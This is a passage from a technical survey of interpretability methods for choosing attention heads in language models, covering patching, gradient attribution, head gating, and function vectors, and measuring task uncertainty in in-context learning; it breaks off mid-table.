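Patching a head shows how much it affects an answer, but a researcher must first decide which heads to patch. Even Pythia-410M, a small open model, has 24 layers with 16 heads each, or 384 heads. The methods for choosing among them differ in how much compute they take and how often they rank the wrong heads highest.

### Patching every head

The most direct method is to patch each head in turn, average its effect over many pairs of prompts, and rank the heads by that average. For $n$ pairs of a clean prompt $x_k$ and a corrupted prompt $x_k^*$, the average causal effect of head $h$ on the logit difference $D$ is

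$$\mathrm{ACE}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[D\big(x_k \mid h \leftarrow h(x_k^*)\big) - D(x_k)\Big]$$

Every patch requires its own run of the model. Pythia-410M has 384 heads, so patching each one on 100 prompt pairs takes 38,400 runs, and testing 20 token positions separately would raise that to 768,000. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example, in which the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion combinations of a neuron and a position on a 1,024-token prompt.

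Effects with opposite signs on different pairs can cancel in this average. Averaging the absolute effects avoids this, but random variation then also raises the average.

Exact patching makes no approximation error on a given pair, but the effect varies between pairs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for edges (connections from one component to another) in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often about half its mean. An average over 100 prompts would then have a standard error of about 5% of the mean, which is small enough to identify a head with a large effect but too large to rank heads whose effects are nearly equal.

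### Estimating effects from gradients

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate. It multiplies the change in a head's output by the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that output:

$$\hat I(h) = \big(h(x^*) - h(x)\big)^{\top} \nabla_h D(x)$$

Two forward passes give the activations on the two prompts, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all heads and positions at once. For 100 prompt pairs, this takes 300 passes instead of 38,400.

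The estimate assumes that the logit difference changes linearly as the head's output moves from its clean to its corrupted value. Kramár and colleagues describe two cases where this assumption makes the estimate miss important components. One occurs when researchers patch the keys or queries of a head whose attention is saturated. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and one has a matching score 6 higher than the other, so its weight is 0.998. If the corrupted key lowers that score by 8, the weight falls to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the slope of the softmax at the starting point is only 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a drop of 0.02. Kramár and colleagues solve this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the model.

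The other problem is that a head's direct and indirect effects can cancel. Suppose a head directly raises the logit difference by 1.00 and lowers it by 0.90 through later components, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Self-repair produces this kind of opposition. To detect such heads, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates.

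Patching a head's output bypasses that head's own softmax, so the errors must arise in later components. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a second-order term to account for the curvature of this later computation:

$$\hat I_2(h) = \hat I(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta, \qquad \delta = h(x^*) - h(x)$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output score with respect to the head's output. The correction takes one extra backward pass per head. A large change can be split into several smaller steps.

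Zhang and Wang compared the methods with exact patching. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients (10 points) | Second-order term (5 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John and Mary | 18.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary | 19.8 | too costly | 3.5 |
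| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.7 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
| Pythia-410M, factual completion | 68.7 | 63.9 | 64.4 |

Of these tasks, factual completion is the closest to asking whether a model knows something, and on this task, every method remained far from the exact effects. The way Zhang and Wang changed the prompts may also have contributed to this gap. They swapped names in the sentences about John and Mary, but put a random token into the factual prompts, which is a less natural change.

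Errors of this size can change which heads a researcher selects. In GPT-2, a head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th by attribution patching. Adding the second-order term moved it up to 12th. But for Pythia-410M on the sentences with John and Mary, applying that term in a single step increased the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while applying it in five steps reduced the error to 18.0%.

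The integrated gradients in the table average the gradient over several points between the clean and the corrupted activation. In the example with the saturated head, averaging the slope at the midpoints of five equal steps predicts a drop of 0.89, compared with the true drop of 0.88. But Zhang and Wang estimate that doing this separately for each head takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more.

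### Scoring connections

Edge attribution patching applies the same approximation to edges. A high score for an edge from head A to head B suggests that A affects the answer through B, which a score for A alone can't show. Researchers have used it to look for the connections behind stated confidence. But its scores can agree poorly with those from exact patching. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports an $R^2$ of 0.27 between the two sets of scores, with gradient estimates about twice as large as the real effects.

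*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP-IG, a version with integrated gradients. One common variant gradually moves the whole input from the clean to the corrupted prompt and averages the gradients for all edges over the same $m$ points along the way. This takes about $m$ backward passes per prompt pair, regardless of the number of edges. But because every component changes at once along this path, the average no longer estimates the effect of changing only one edge.

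Using more prompts reduces random variation in these scores but not consistent bias. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, correct for this bias by using the tendency of a head's error to recur from prompt to prompt. They patched heads exactly on a set of calibration prompts in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, calculated each head's average error, and added it to that head's average estimate on new prompts. This reduced the error of the averages on factual completion by 75% to 79%. The calibration saves computation only if the analysis is long enough, which can require up to a few thousand prompts.

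Smaller studies usually use a simpler remedy. Kramár and colleagues rank all components by the gradient estimate, then patch them exactly, starting from the top. This removes false positives but misses any head ranked too low to be tested, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to check for large effects.

### Learning a gate for each head

All these scores change one component at a time and require pairs of prompts. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, instead fit a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1 for every head at once, on any dataset with target texts. The model's weights stay fixed. The gates minimise

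$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

where $y$ is the target text and $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the sigmoid function, clipped so that it can't grow without limit. The first term lowers the gates of heads that make the target less likely and raises those of heads that make it more likely. A head with no effect on the target gets no push in either direction, so a gate near 1 could belong to a useful head or to an idle one.

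The second term separates these cases. After an initial fit with $\lambda = 0$, Nam and colleagues refit the gates twice, once with a positive $\lambda$, which pushes them towards 1, and once with a negative $\lambda$, which pushes them towards 0. They call the results $G^+$ and $G^-$. The gate values in the examples below are invented.

| Role of the head | Score | Example: $G^+$, $G^-$ | Value |
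|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | $G^-$ | 0.98, 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Interfering | $1 - G^+$ | 0.05, 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Irrelevant | $G^+(1 - G^-)$ | 0.97, 0.04 | 0.93 |

The fits take minutes even for models with billions of parameters. Nam and colleagues checked the scores on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters by switching heads off in order of each score. Switching off facilitating heads made the target text less likely, switching off interfering heads made it more likely, and switching off irrelevant heads hardly changed its likelihood. On questions about syntax, 63% of heads had an irrelevance score of at least 0.5. On math problems, 39% did, and 53% had a facilitation score of at least 0.5.

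The labels of individual heads were much less stable. Across ten random seeds, 68.5% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B had a facilitation score of at least 0.5 on syntax in at least one run, but only 1.4% did in every run. On math the figures were 75.0% and 25.3%. If either of two heads is enough for a task, the pressure towards 0 will remove one of them, and the seed may determine which. A single fit can therefore find a set of heads that is sufficient without showing that any particular head in it is necessary.

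Nam and colleagues also compared the gates with patching. Facilitation scores were higher for heads that patching had linked to a task, including those that carry function vectors (sums of head outputs that can induce a task in another prompt). However, the comparison used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 fits, so a single fit could miss many of these heads.

A contrastive version fits one set of gates to keep one behaviour and remove another. Nam and colleagues tried to remove a model's ability to follow written instructions while keeping its ability to infer a task from examples. On a task left out of the fitting, turning singular nouns into plurals, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% with instructions but only to 92% with examples. The reverse worked less well, since removing learning from examples also reduced accuracy with instructions to 21%.

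A facilitating head makes the target text more likely, which may be unrelated to confidence. To study confidence this way, researchers have to choose targets that depend on it, or compare questions the model gets right with questions it gets wrong. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) adapts the method to overconfident errors.

### Attention patterns and probes as shortcuts

Choosing heads without intervening at all takes even less compute. A researcher might pick the heads that attend most strongly to a relevant word, or train a probe on each head's output and keep the heads with the most accurate probes. Both methods find correlations, so the chosen heads may have no effect on the answer. Kadem and Zheng recount two findings from 2019 that show this risk. In one, the heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the most important. In the other, heads that attended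 strongly to the neighbouring token were among the least important, while heads that attended to rare words mattered a great deal despite lower average attention.

Selecting heads by probe accuracy can also favor heads whose probes scored well by luck. Suppose none of the 384 heads in Pythia-410M carries any information about whether an answer is right, and a researcher tests each head's probe on 50 right and 50 wrong answers. Each probe would score around 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If their errors were independent, the best probe would score about 65% by chance, but only around 50% on new questions.

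Attention patterns and probes are still useful for making a shortlist, but the heads on it need the same interventions as any others.

### Choosing layers and token positions

In a layer sweep, a researcher repeats one intervention at every layer. Suppose a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt differ only in one early token. Copying the clean run's residual stream into the corrupted run at that token's position before the first layer restores the clean answer, because nothing else differs. Copying it at the final position after the last layer also restores the answer, because that vector determines the logits. Somewhere between these layers, patching the early position stops working and patching the final position starts to work. Only attention heads move information between positions, so the heads in the layers where this change happens are good candidates for intervention.

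To make a probe heatmap, researchers train a probe at each combination of layer and position and plot its accuracy on a grid. Information that a head writes at layer 10 may still be readable at layer 20, so high accuracy at a layer doesn't show that the layer produced the information. In the last layers, a probe for correctness may mostly measure the model's token confidence.

Some interventions run only if a probe's score crosses a threshold, for example when it predicts that the model will answer incorrectly. Within a single run, these interventions have to act downstream of the probe. If the probe reads layer 20 at the last token of a question, the first 20 layers have already run at that position. A researcher can still change later layers there, or any layer at the tokens that follow. Changing layer 12 at the same position requires a second run, and the change may alter the probe's score.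 The researcher can still use the first run's score to decide whether to intervene. A better score in the second run would not prove that the intervention helped, since it may have changed what the probe reads without improving the answer.

A large effect in one layer can also mean that the model is fragile there. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this in image classifiers by ablating whole blocks rather than single heads. They replaced each block's output with its average, then repeated the test after shuffling the coordinates of the resulting change, so that it kept its size but no longer matched what the block had computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, ablating a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled change lowered it by nearly as much. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention,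 the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change. How far this applies to heads in language models is unknown, but the control is easy to add to a layer sweep.

### A worked case: heads that respond to the balance of evidence

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) describe each step of their selection in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They gave Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 symbols, each either B or C, followed by 50 copies of A and a request to answer "various" or "successful", neither of which was correct. They measured the logit difference between the two words with 150 Bs and with 50 Bs, and called the change in this difference the count effect. They used four orderings of the Bs and Cs: Bs first, Bs last, alternating, and random.

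Li and colleagues intervened only at the final position of the prompt, in two ways. They set the outputs of the chosen heads to zero, and they replaced them with the heads' average outputs from prompts with the other count. If $\Delta$ is the count effect in the intact model, $\Delta_{\text{abl}}$ the count effect after ablation, and $\Gamma$ the change that the replacement produces in the expected direction, they calculate

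$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{abl}}|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

Recovery is averaged over both directions, from the high count to the low count and back. Overshooting lowers recovery, so a replacement that shifts the logit difference by 1.5 times the count effect has a recovery of 0.5.

They chose the heads in three stages:

1. They calculated how much each head's direct contribution to the logit difference changed between the two counts, and kept the 192 heads with the largest change.
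2. They intervened on each of these heads alone and kept the best 48.
3. They built a set one head at a time, always adding the head that most improved the average of removal and recovery for the whole set, up to a maximum of 12.

The first stage takes little compute but tends to select heads that act directly on the answer, which is a reason to keep as many as half of the heads. The last stage tests heads together, so it can detect a pair that compensate for each other. It needs at most 510 set evaluations, compared with about 70 billion for trying every set of 12 among the 48 candidates.

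| Order of symbols | Count effect | Heads chosen | Removal | Recovery | Removal by random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 0.239 | 1 | 90.6% | 97.4% | 2.0% |
| Bs last | 1.965 | 12 | 65.5% | 75.9% | 4.3% |
| Alternating | 1.659 | 3 | 91.6% | 91.4% | 6.1% |
| Random | 3.184 | about 7 | 86.6% | 82.3% | 6.9% |

The random sets contained the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen sets, so the number and depth of the heads can't explain the difference. When the chosen heads were ablated only at the symbol positions in a separate check, the count effect fell by between 0.1% and 5.9%, so these heads evidently act mainly where the model is about to answer.

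The same heads also mattered for other counts. On three new pairs of counts, ablating them removed an average of 61% to 84% of the effect, depending on the ordering. The heads transferred less well between orderings. With sets of eight heads, recovery on a different ordering ranged from −0.84 to 0.89. A negative score means the replacement moved the model further from the target. Changing the number of Bs also changes their positions in the prompt, so the heads may respond partly to position.

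The choice of answer words mattered too. Intervening on heads chosen using "various" and "successful" as the answer words removed 77% of the count effect when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". Choosing new heads for "cat" and "dog" raised this to 64%. Some of the heads therefore probably help produce particular words rather than weigh the symbols.

Li and colleagues then tested whether heads chosen on symbols affect decisions about ordinary sentences. The model read sixteen reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and had to say whether more of them supported one state than the other. Each state word appeared eight times, so counting those words would not give the answer. The intact model was right 77.2% of the time.

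Ablating eight heads chosen only on symbolic prompts with yes or no answers lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Ablating random sets of heads matched by size and layer lowered it by 0.8 points, and ablating eight heads chosen on the sentences themselves lowered it by 15.2 points. In separate runs with more topics and wordings, accuracy fell by 7.4 points for Pythia-410M, 8.6 for Pythia-1B and 4.9 for GPT-2. These figures have no confidence intervals, and the selection used only one seed.

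The transfer is evidence that the heads chosen with symbolic prompts are also relevant to language, but it has at least two explanations. The heads may help compare amounts of evidence, or they may help write "yes" and "no" in both tasks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. One could test the second by choosing heads on yes-or-no questions that involve no counting. If ablating those heads lowered accuracy just as much, there would be little reason to think the original heads have anything to do with evidence.

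### Requirements for a sound selection

A selected set of heads or layers needs testing on prompts that weren't used to choose it. Li and colleagues used separate batches, but three of their four orderings allow only one prompt for each count, so for those three the second batch repeated the first. Only the new counts test these orderings on unseen prompts. The sentence task separated the selection and test data more cleanly, with different topics and newly written paraphrases in the test data.

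Ablating random sets of heads, matched by size and layer, tests whether the choice of heads matters. This control doesn't account for the search that selected the heads, which can fit chance patterns in the data. For the random ordering, Li and colleagues therefore repeated the whole selection 99 times with randomised count labels. The true labels gave a p-value of 0.01, the smallest possible with 99 repetitions.

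Researchers should state in advance a rule for how many heads to select, because otherwise they can keep adding heads until the result looks good. In their higher-precision runs, Li and colleagues stop at the first set with a removal of at least 0.85 and a recovery of at least 0.70, and mark the selection as failed if 12 heads don't reach both thresholds. Depending on the ordering, between 17% and 31% of the head additions they checked lowered the joint score.

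Finally, repeating the selection should give similar heads. The usual measure of similarity is the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. Li and colleagues list the heads for three seeds with the random ordering. Five heads appear in all three sets, but the lowest Jaccard index between two sets is 0.56. They found identical sets for the other orderings, but this is weak evidence of stability because each seed used the same prompts.

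Méloux and colleagues also found an average overlap of 0.56 when they repeatedly resampled the prompts for edge attribution methods in three models. Paraphrasing the prompts had less effect, with an average overlap of 0.80. The method's settings could matter far more. In one Llama model, some choices of gradient estimator and averaging method produced sets of edges with an overlap below 0.1 with a typical result.

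Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a result stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. This is very strict for small sets, since two sets of eight heads that share seven have an overlap of only 0.78. It may be more informative to report how often each head is selected and what effect ablating each resampled set has on new prompts. In studies of model confidence, those prompts should cover several subjects, because a signal found on trivia may not carry over to math.

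## Task representations and uncertainty about the task

A model may split its probability between two answers because it lacks a fact, or because the prompt leaves the task unclear. In the prompt "put: put, cut: cut, walk:", both examples fit two tasks, forming the past tense and copying the word, so the answer could be "walked" or "walk". Even a model that makes no mistakes on either task has reason to divide its probability here. Some attention heads carry a representation of the task, which researchers can take from one prompt and insert into another to study this kind of uncertainty fairly directly.

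### Finding and injecting a function vector

Researchers call the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights, in-context learning. Todd, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small set of heads carries the task, and named the sum of their outputs a function vector. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, restate the procedure, which starts with a search for these heads:

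1. Run the model on many prompts for one task $t$, such as giving antonyms, each with ten correct examples. Average each head's output at the last token of the prompt. Call this average $\bar a^t$.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" becomes "hot: short, tall: cold, big:". The words and the format stay the same, but the examples no longer show the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, replace one head's output with $\bar a^t$, and measure how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rises.

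The score of head $a$ is the average of this rise over many prompts:

$$S(a) = P(y \mid \tilde p;\; a \leftarrow \bar a^t) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

This is the ranking by average causal effect from the previous section, with probability in place of the logit difference. Step 1 averages the head's output because its output on a single prompt could contain the answer itself, such as "small" for "big". The average over many prompts mostly keeps what the prompts have in common, which is the task.

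To build the function vector, one adds up the average outputs of the set $A$ of heads with the highest scores. To inject it, one adds the sum to the residual stream at the last token of another prompt, usually about a third of the way through the layers:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in A} \bar a^t, \qquad h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + v_t$$

Yin and Steinhardt tested this on 40 tasks, injecting vectors built from the top 2% of heads into prompts with shuffled answers. In most of their models, this recovered most of the accuracy lost to shuffling, though Pythia-2.8B was an exception. The later layers can evidently carry out a task when they receive its vector. However, the injection adds the outputs of heads from many layers at a single layer, which never happens in an ordinary run. Testing whether the model needs these heads requires ablation.

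### Function-vector heads and induction heads

An older explanation of in-context learning relied on induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To measure induction, they used random sequences of 50 tokens, each repeated. For each token in the second copy, they recorded how much attention each head gave to the token that had followed it in the first copy. They then took the top 2% of heads by each score.

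In seven of the 12 models, no head was classed as both an induction head and a function-vector head, and in the rest the overlap was only 5% to 15%. But the two scores were related. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high on function-vector score. Ablating a large set of induction heads will therefore also remove some heads that help represent the task.

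Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this by ablating heads of one kind while sparing the top 2% of the other. They used mean ablation and measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they hadn't used to find the function-vector heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still lowered it substantially, and the gap grew with model size. In the smallest model the two kinds mattered about equally, which helps explain why earlier work on small models favoured induction heads.

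Another reason for the disagreement is that some earlier researchers measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more in the models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank with size.

Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction is a stepping stone to function vectors. In training checkpoints of the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up carrying function vectors had high induction scores early on, while none changed from function-vector heads to induction heads. Suppressing induction heads during training could test this hypothesis.

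### Why replacing one position transferred no task

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, obtained a result that seems to contradict these findings. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five examples of one of eight simple tasks, such as writing a word in capitals or repeating it. From layer 4 onward, a probe could identify the task with 100% accuracy from the residual stream vector at the last token of the examples. They averaged this vector over ten prompts for one task, then replaced the vector at the same position in prompts for another task with this average. The model never switched to the first task, whichever of its 28 layers they changed.

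The experiment differs from a function-vector injection in three ways:

| | Function vector | Cheng and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Adds the summed outputs of selected heads | Replaces the whole residual-stream vector |
| Position | Last token of the prompt | Last token of the examples, a separator, or first token of the query |
| Receiving prompt | No examples, or shuffled ones | Five clear examples of another task |

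The receiving prompt probably matters most, because if one overwrites the vector at the end of the fifth example, later heads can still read the original task from the other four. Cheng and Zhang's control fits this explanation, since setting that vector to zero at layer 14 left accuracy at 100%. Their result is therefore weak evidence against function vectors, which act at the last token of the prompt, after the heads have collected information from all the examples. It is still a good example of a position where a perfectly accurate probe does not predict the effect of replacing the vector.

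Replacement at the first query token also transferred nothing, but adding strong noise there in layers 0 to 14 eliminated 53% to 100% of the accuracy. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the query position is necessary. But that token is part of the word the model has to transform, so the noise may have destroyed information about the input rather than the task.

Changing many positions together did transfer tasks. When Cheng and Zhang replaced the vectors at every token of the five examples at layer 8, the model switched from repeating words to writing them in capitals on 96% of 50 prompts. Replacing only the tokens of the example answers worked almost as well (94%), while replacing only those of the example inputs had no effect. Across three pairs of tasks, replacing all of the roughly 19 answer tokens transferred the task 90% of the time, but replacing ten of them did so only 10% of the time.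 By layer 16, even the full replacement worked on only 10% of prompts, presumably because the later positions had already received the information.

The 96% comes from one favourable pair of tasks. Across all 56 ordered pairs, replacing the answer tokens transferred the task 16.7% of the time on average, and only seven pairs reached 50%. Small differences in format could block the transfer completely. Vectors from prompts that asked for a word in capitals did not work in prompts that asked for the same word in capitals with a full stop. But transfer between labelling sentiment as "positive" or "negative" and labelling it as "good" or "bad" succeeded 95% to 100% of the time. Cheng and Zhang infer that the examples carry templates for the output rather than abstract tasks. This could be true of the vectors at the example tokens but not of function vectors, since the heads that build function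 vectors may use only part of what they read.

### Prompts that fit two tasks

When a prompt contains examples of several tasks, a model can give probability to the right answers for more than one of them. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested this with prompts that mixed 20 examples of each task. In one set of tasks, the examples paired a country with its capital, with its continent, or with its own name in capital letters. GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B all gave noticeable probability to the correct answers for at least two tasks in each set. They did not divide it evenly, and GPT-3.5 strongly favored the capital city. In such a case, a model can have low token confidence even when it is nearly certain of the answer to each separate task.

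Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, examined how the heads combine the examples, mainly in Gemma-2-2B. They calculated a function vector for each prompt rather than averaging over many prompts. To isolate one example's contribution, they restricted the last token's attention to that example and the query. A weighted sum of these contributions closely matched the full prompt's function vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Injecting this sum recovered most of the full vector's effect on accuracy.

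They then built prompts with about twice as many ambiguous examples as clear ones. An ambiguous example, like "put: put", fits more than one task. In one past-tense task, three of the ten examples were clear, and in the intact model they received 61% of the function-vector heads' attention. When Wang and colleagues cut attention between the examples, that share fell to 32%, close to the 30% expected from an even split. For this task, then, most of the extra attention to clear examples depends on each example's representation including information from earlier examples.

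On some other tasks, the heads attended more to clear examples than to ambiguous ones even without the exchange of information between examples. Replacing the keys of ambiguous examples with keys from clear ones removed this preference, so the keys help produce it. Wang and colleagues also combined queries and keys from one version of the model with values from the other. They found that the exchange improved function vectors mainly by changing where the heads attended, and less consistently by changing the values they read there.

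The representation of a wrong task can also grow stronger. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a separate group of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, called lexical task heads. Multiplying the output of such a head by the unembedding matrix gives the highest scores to tokens that describe the task, such as "cities" when the prompt asks for a capital. Unlike function-vector heads, lexical task heads are largely the same whether the prompt gives examples or instructions, with an average overlap of 73%.

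Yang and colleagues gave a model a prompt with the examples "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea", followed by "Bluesmobile:". The intended task was to name the producer, but North Korea is both the producer and the country of the Hwasong-6 missile. The model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". In prompts with such an ambiguous example, fewer heads represented the producer task and their outputs were weaker, while the heads for the country task were more active. This analysis, which they call exploratory, only compares activations. In a separate intervention on failed prompts, they replaced the lexical task heads' outputs with amplified averages from successful prompts, which corrected some of the answers. A weak task signal can therefore cause errors, although the experiment did not separate errors due to ambiguity from other errors.

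### Task vectors and Bayesian beliefs

An ideal reasoner would weigh the possible tasks by Bayes' rule. Suppose one of two dice produced a sequence of rolls, and each was equally likely to be chosen. Die A shows a six half the time and die B a sixth of the time. After two sixes, the probability of die A is

$$\frac{(1/2)^2}{(1/2)^2 + (1/6)^2} = 0.9$$

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) asked whether a model's activations contain such probabilities. They trained small transformers from scratch on sequences of this kind. The models for dice and for Markov chains (in which each token depends on the one before) had six layers with two heads each, and the model for linear regression had 16 layers. The main experiments used three possible tasks, so the exact posterior probability of each was known at every step.

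They defined the task vector $\theta_k$ as the difference between the average residual-stream vector for task $k$ and the average over all tasks, after a long context. They then approximated the residual stream $h_t$ at position $t$ as

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ is the overall average at that position, $\nu_{s_t}$ depends only on the current token, and the weights $\beta_{t,k}$ are non-negative and add up to one. In the example with two dice, a model that follows Bayes' rule would hold $0.9\,\theta_A + 0.1\,\theta_B$. In all three experiments, the fitted weights closely tracked the true posterior as the context grew.

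Yan and colleagues also tested whether the models use these weights, by intervening on the residual stream rather than on single heads. At each position, they replaced the mixture of task vectors with a randomly weighted one and compared the output with the prediction that the new weights imply. The intervention lowered the KL divergence between the two, which is zero for identical distributions, from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. When they assigned the weights to the wrong task vectors or rotated the vectors within their plane, the divergence was between 0.14 and 0.20.

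This evidence is strong for the tasks on which these small models were trained, but on new tasks the models relied on other directions in the residual stream. Removing the task vectors' subspace eliminated the benefit of context on the main training tasks for dice and Markov chains, but only 12% to 13% of it on new tasks. On a task that planted a long string of matching brackets among random tokens, the residual stream did not form a compact summary of the task.

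The evidence from full-sized models is weaker. Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements by one of three personas and fitted the same kind of weights at layer 6. The weight on the right persona rose from 1/3 with no statements to 0.95. But they did not intervene on the model, and the correct posterior for these prompts is unknown. Many non-Bayesian rules for combining evidence would also make the weight rise.

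Mixed prompts show why that distinction matters. Xiong and colleagues trained a GPT-2 with about 86 million parameters from scratch on prompts that each contained a single task, then tested it on prompts with examples of two. Its output probabilities roughly followed the proportions of the examples. A Bayesian reasoner who assumes one task per prompt would behave quite differently. Suppose six examples fit task A and four fit task B, both tasks are equally likely beforehand, and an example fits the wrong task only 1% of the time. The odds in favour of A are then

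$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.01}\right)^{6-4} = 9801$$

to 1, rather than 6 to 4. Matching the proportions makes sense only if each example might come from a different task, which never happened in training. It is closer to what one would expect from averaging the examples' contributions, as the function-vector heads in Gemma-2-2B roughly do. A model's division of probability between tasks may therefore reflect how the examples are mixed rather than how likely each task is.

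### Dividing entropy by task

If a set of possible tasks and their probabilities are given, one can separate uncertainty about the task from uncertainty that remains once the task is fixed. Let $x$ be the question, $y$ the answer, $D$ the examples and $\phi$ the task. Then

$$H[p(y \mid x, D)] = \underbrace{I(y; \phi \mid x, D)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(\phi \mid D)}\big[H[p(y \mid x, \phi)]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

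The left side is the entropy of the model's ordinary prediction. The aleatoric term is the average entropy of the predictions for each task, weighted by each task's probability. The epistemic term is the mutual information between the answer and the task, which is how much knowing the task would reduce uncertainty about the answer on average.

Suppose two tasks are equally likely, and the probability of "yes" is 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. The overall probability of "yes" is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Under either task the entropy is

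$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

The aleatoric part is therefore 0.469 bits, and the epistemic part is the remaining 0.531. If both tasks instead gave "yes" a probability of 0.5, the total would still be 1 bit, but all of it would be aleatoric. Token confidence is 0.5 in both cases. More examples would reduce the uncertainty only in the first case, by showing which task is meant.

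In this formula, "epistemic" covers only uncertainty about the task. If a model has correctly identified the task as naming award winners but splits its probability between Sugeno and Tanaka, fixing the task does not reduce its entropy. The formula counts that uncertainty as aleatoric, although it comes from a missing fact. A low epistemic score means that the task is clear, but the model may still lack the knowledge to carry it out.

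### Self-function vectors

Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, use function-vector heads to estimate the aleatoric part. Their method has four stages:

1. They rank heads by causal effect on prompts with shuffled answers, as Todd and colleagues did, and keep the top 20.
2. They run the prompt of interest and add up these heads' outputs at its last token. Because the sum comes from that prompt rather than from an average over many, they call it a self-function vector.
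3. They run the prompt again and add the vector to the residual stream at the last token, a third of the way through the layers.
4. They take the entropy of the new prediction as the aleatoric part, and subtract it from the entropy of the ordinary prediction to get the epistemic part.

The paper's formula for the first stage differs from the one that Yin and Steinhardt give for the method of Todd and colleagues. It subtracts the probability of the right answer on the clean prompt instead of the shuffled one. Suppose this probability is 0.8 on the clean prompt, 0.2 on the shuffled prompt, and 0.3 after patching a head into the shuffled prompt. The head's score should be 0.1, but the paper's formula gives −0.5, which makes a helpful head look harmful. The discrepancy may be only a slip in the notation. It would not change which 20 heads the method selects, because each baseline is the same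 for every head tested on the same prompts.

To test the method, Chung and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions from WordNet, a database of word meanings. One asks which of "leg of lamb", "sexton", "shopper" and "slack" is a type of debris (the answer is "slack"). For questions with two right answers, they raised the share of examples in the prompt that also had two. In a separate change, they mislabeled a growing share of the examples. Both changes should raise aleatoric uncertainty. They also reworded the question and inserted stray symbols, which should raise epistemic uncertainty without changing aleatoric uncertainty.

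The table gives the Spearman correlation between the amount of change and each score. For the first two changes, higher is better, and for the distorted question closer to zero is better.

| Change | Score | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-answer examples | Ordinary entropy | 0.514 | 0.426 | 0.208 |
| Two-answer examples | Average function vector | 0.633 | 0.429 | 0.257 |
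| Two-answer examples | Self-function vector | 0.640 | 0.435 | 0.292 |
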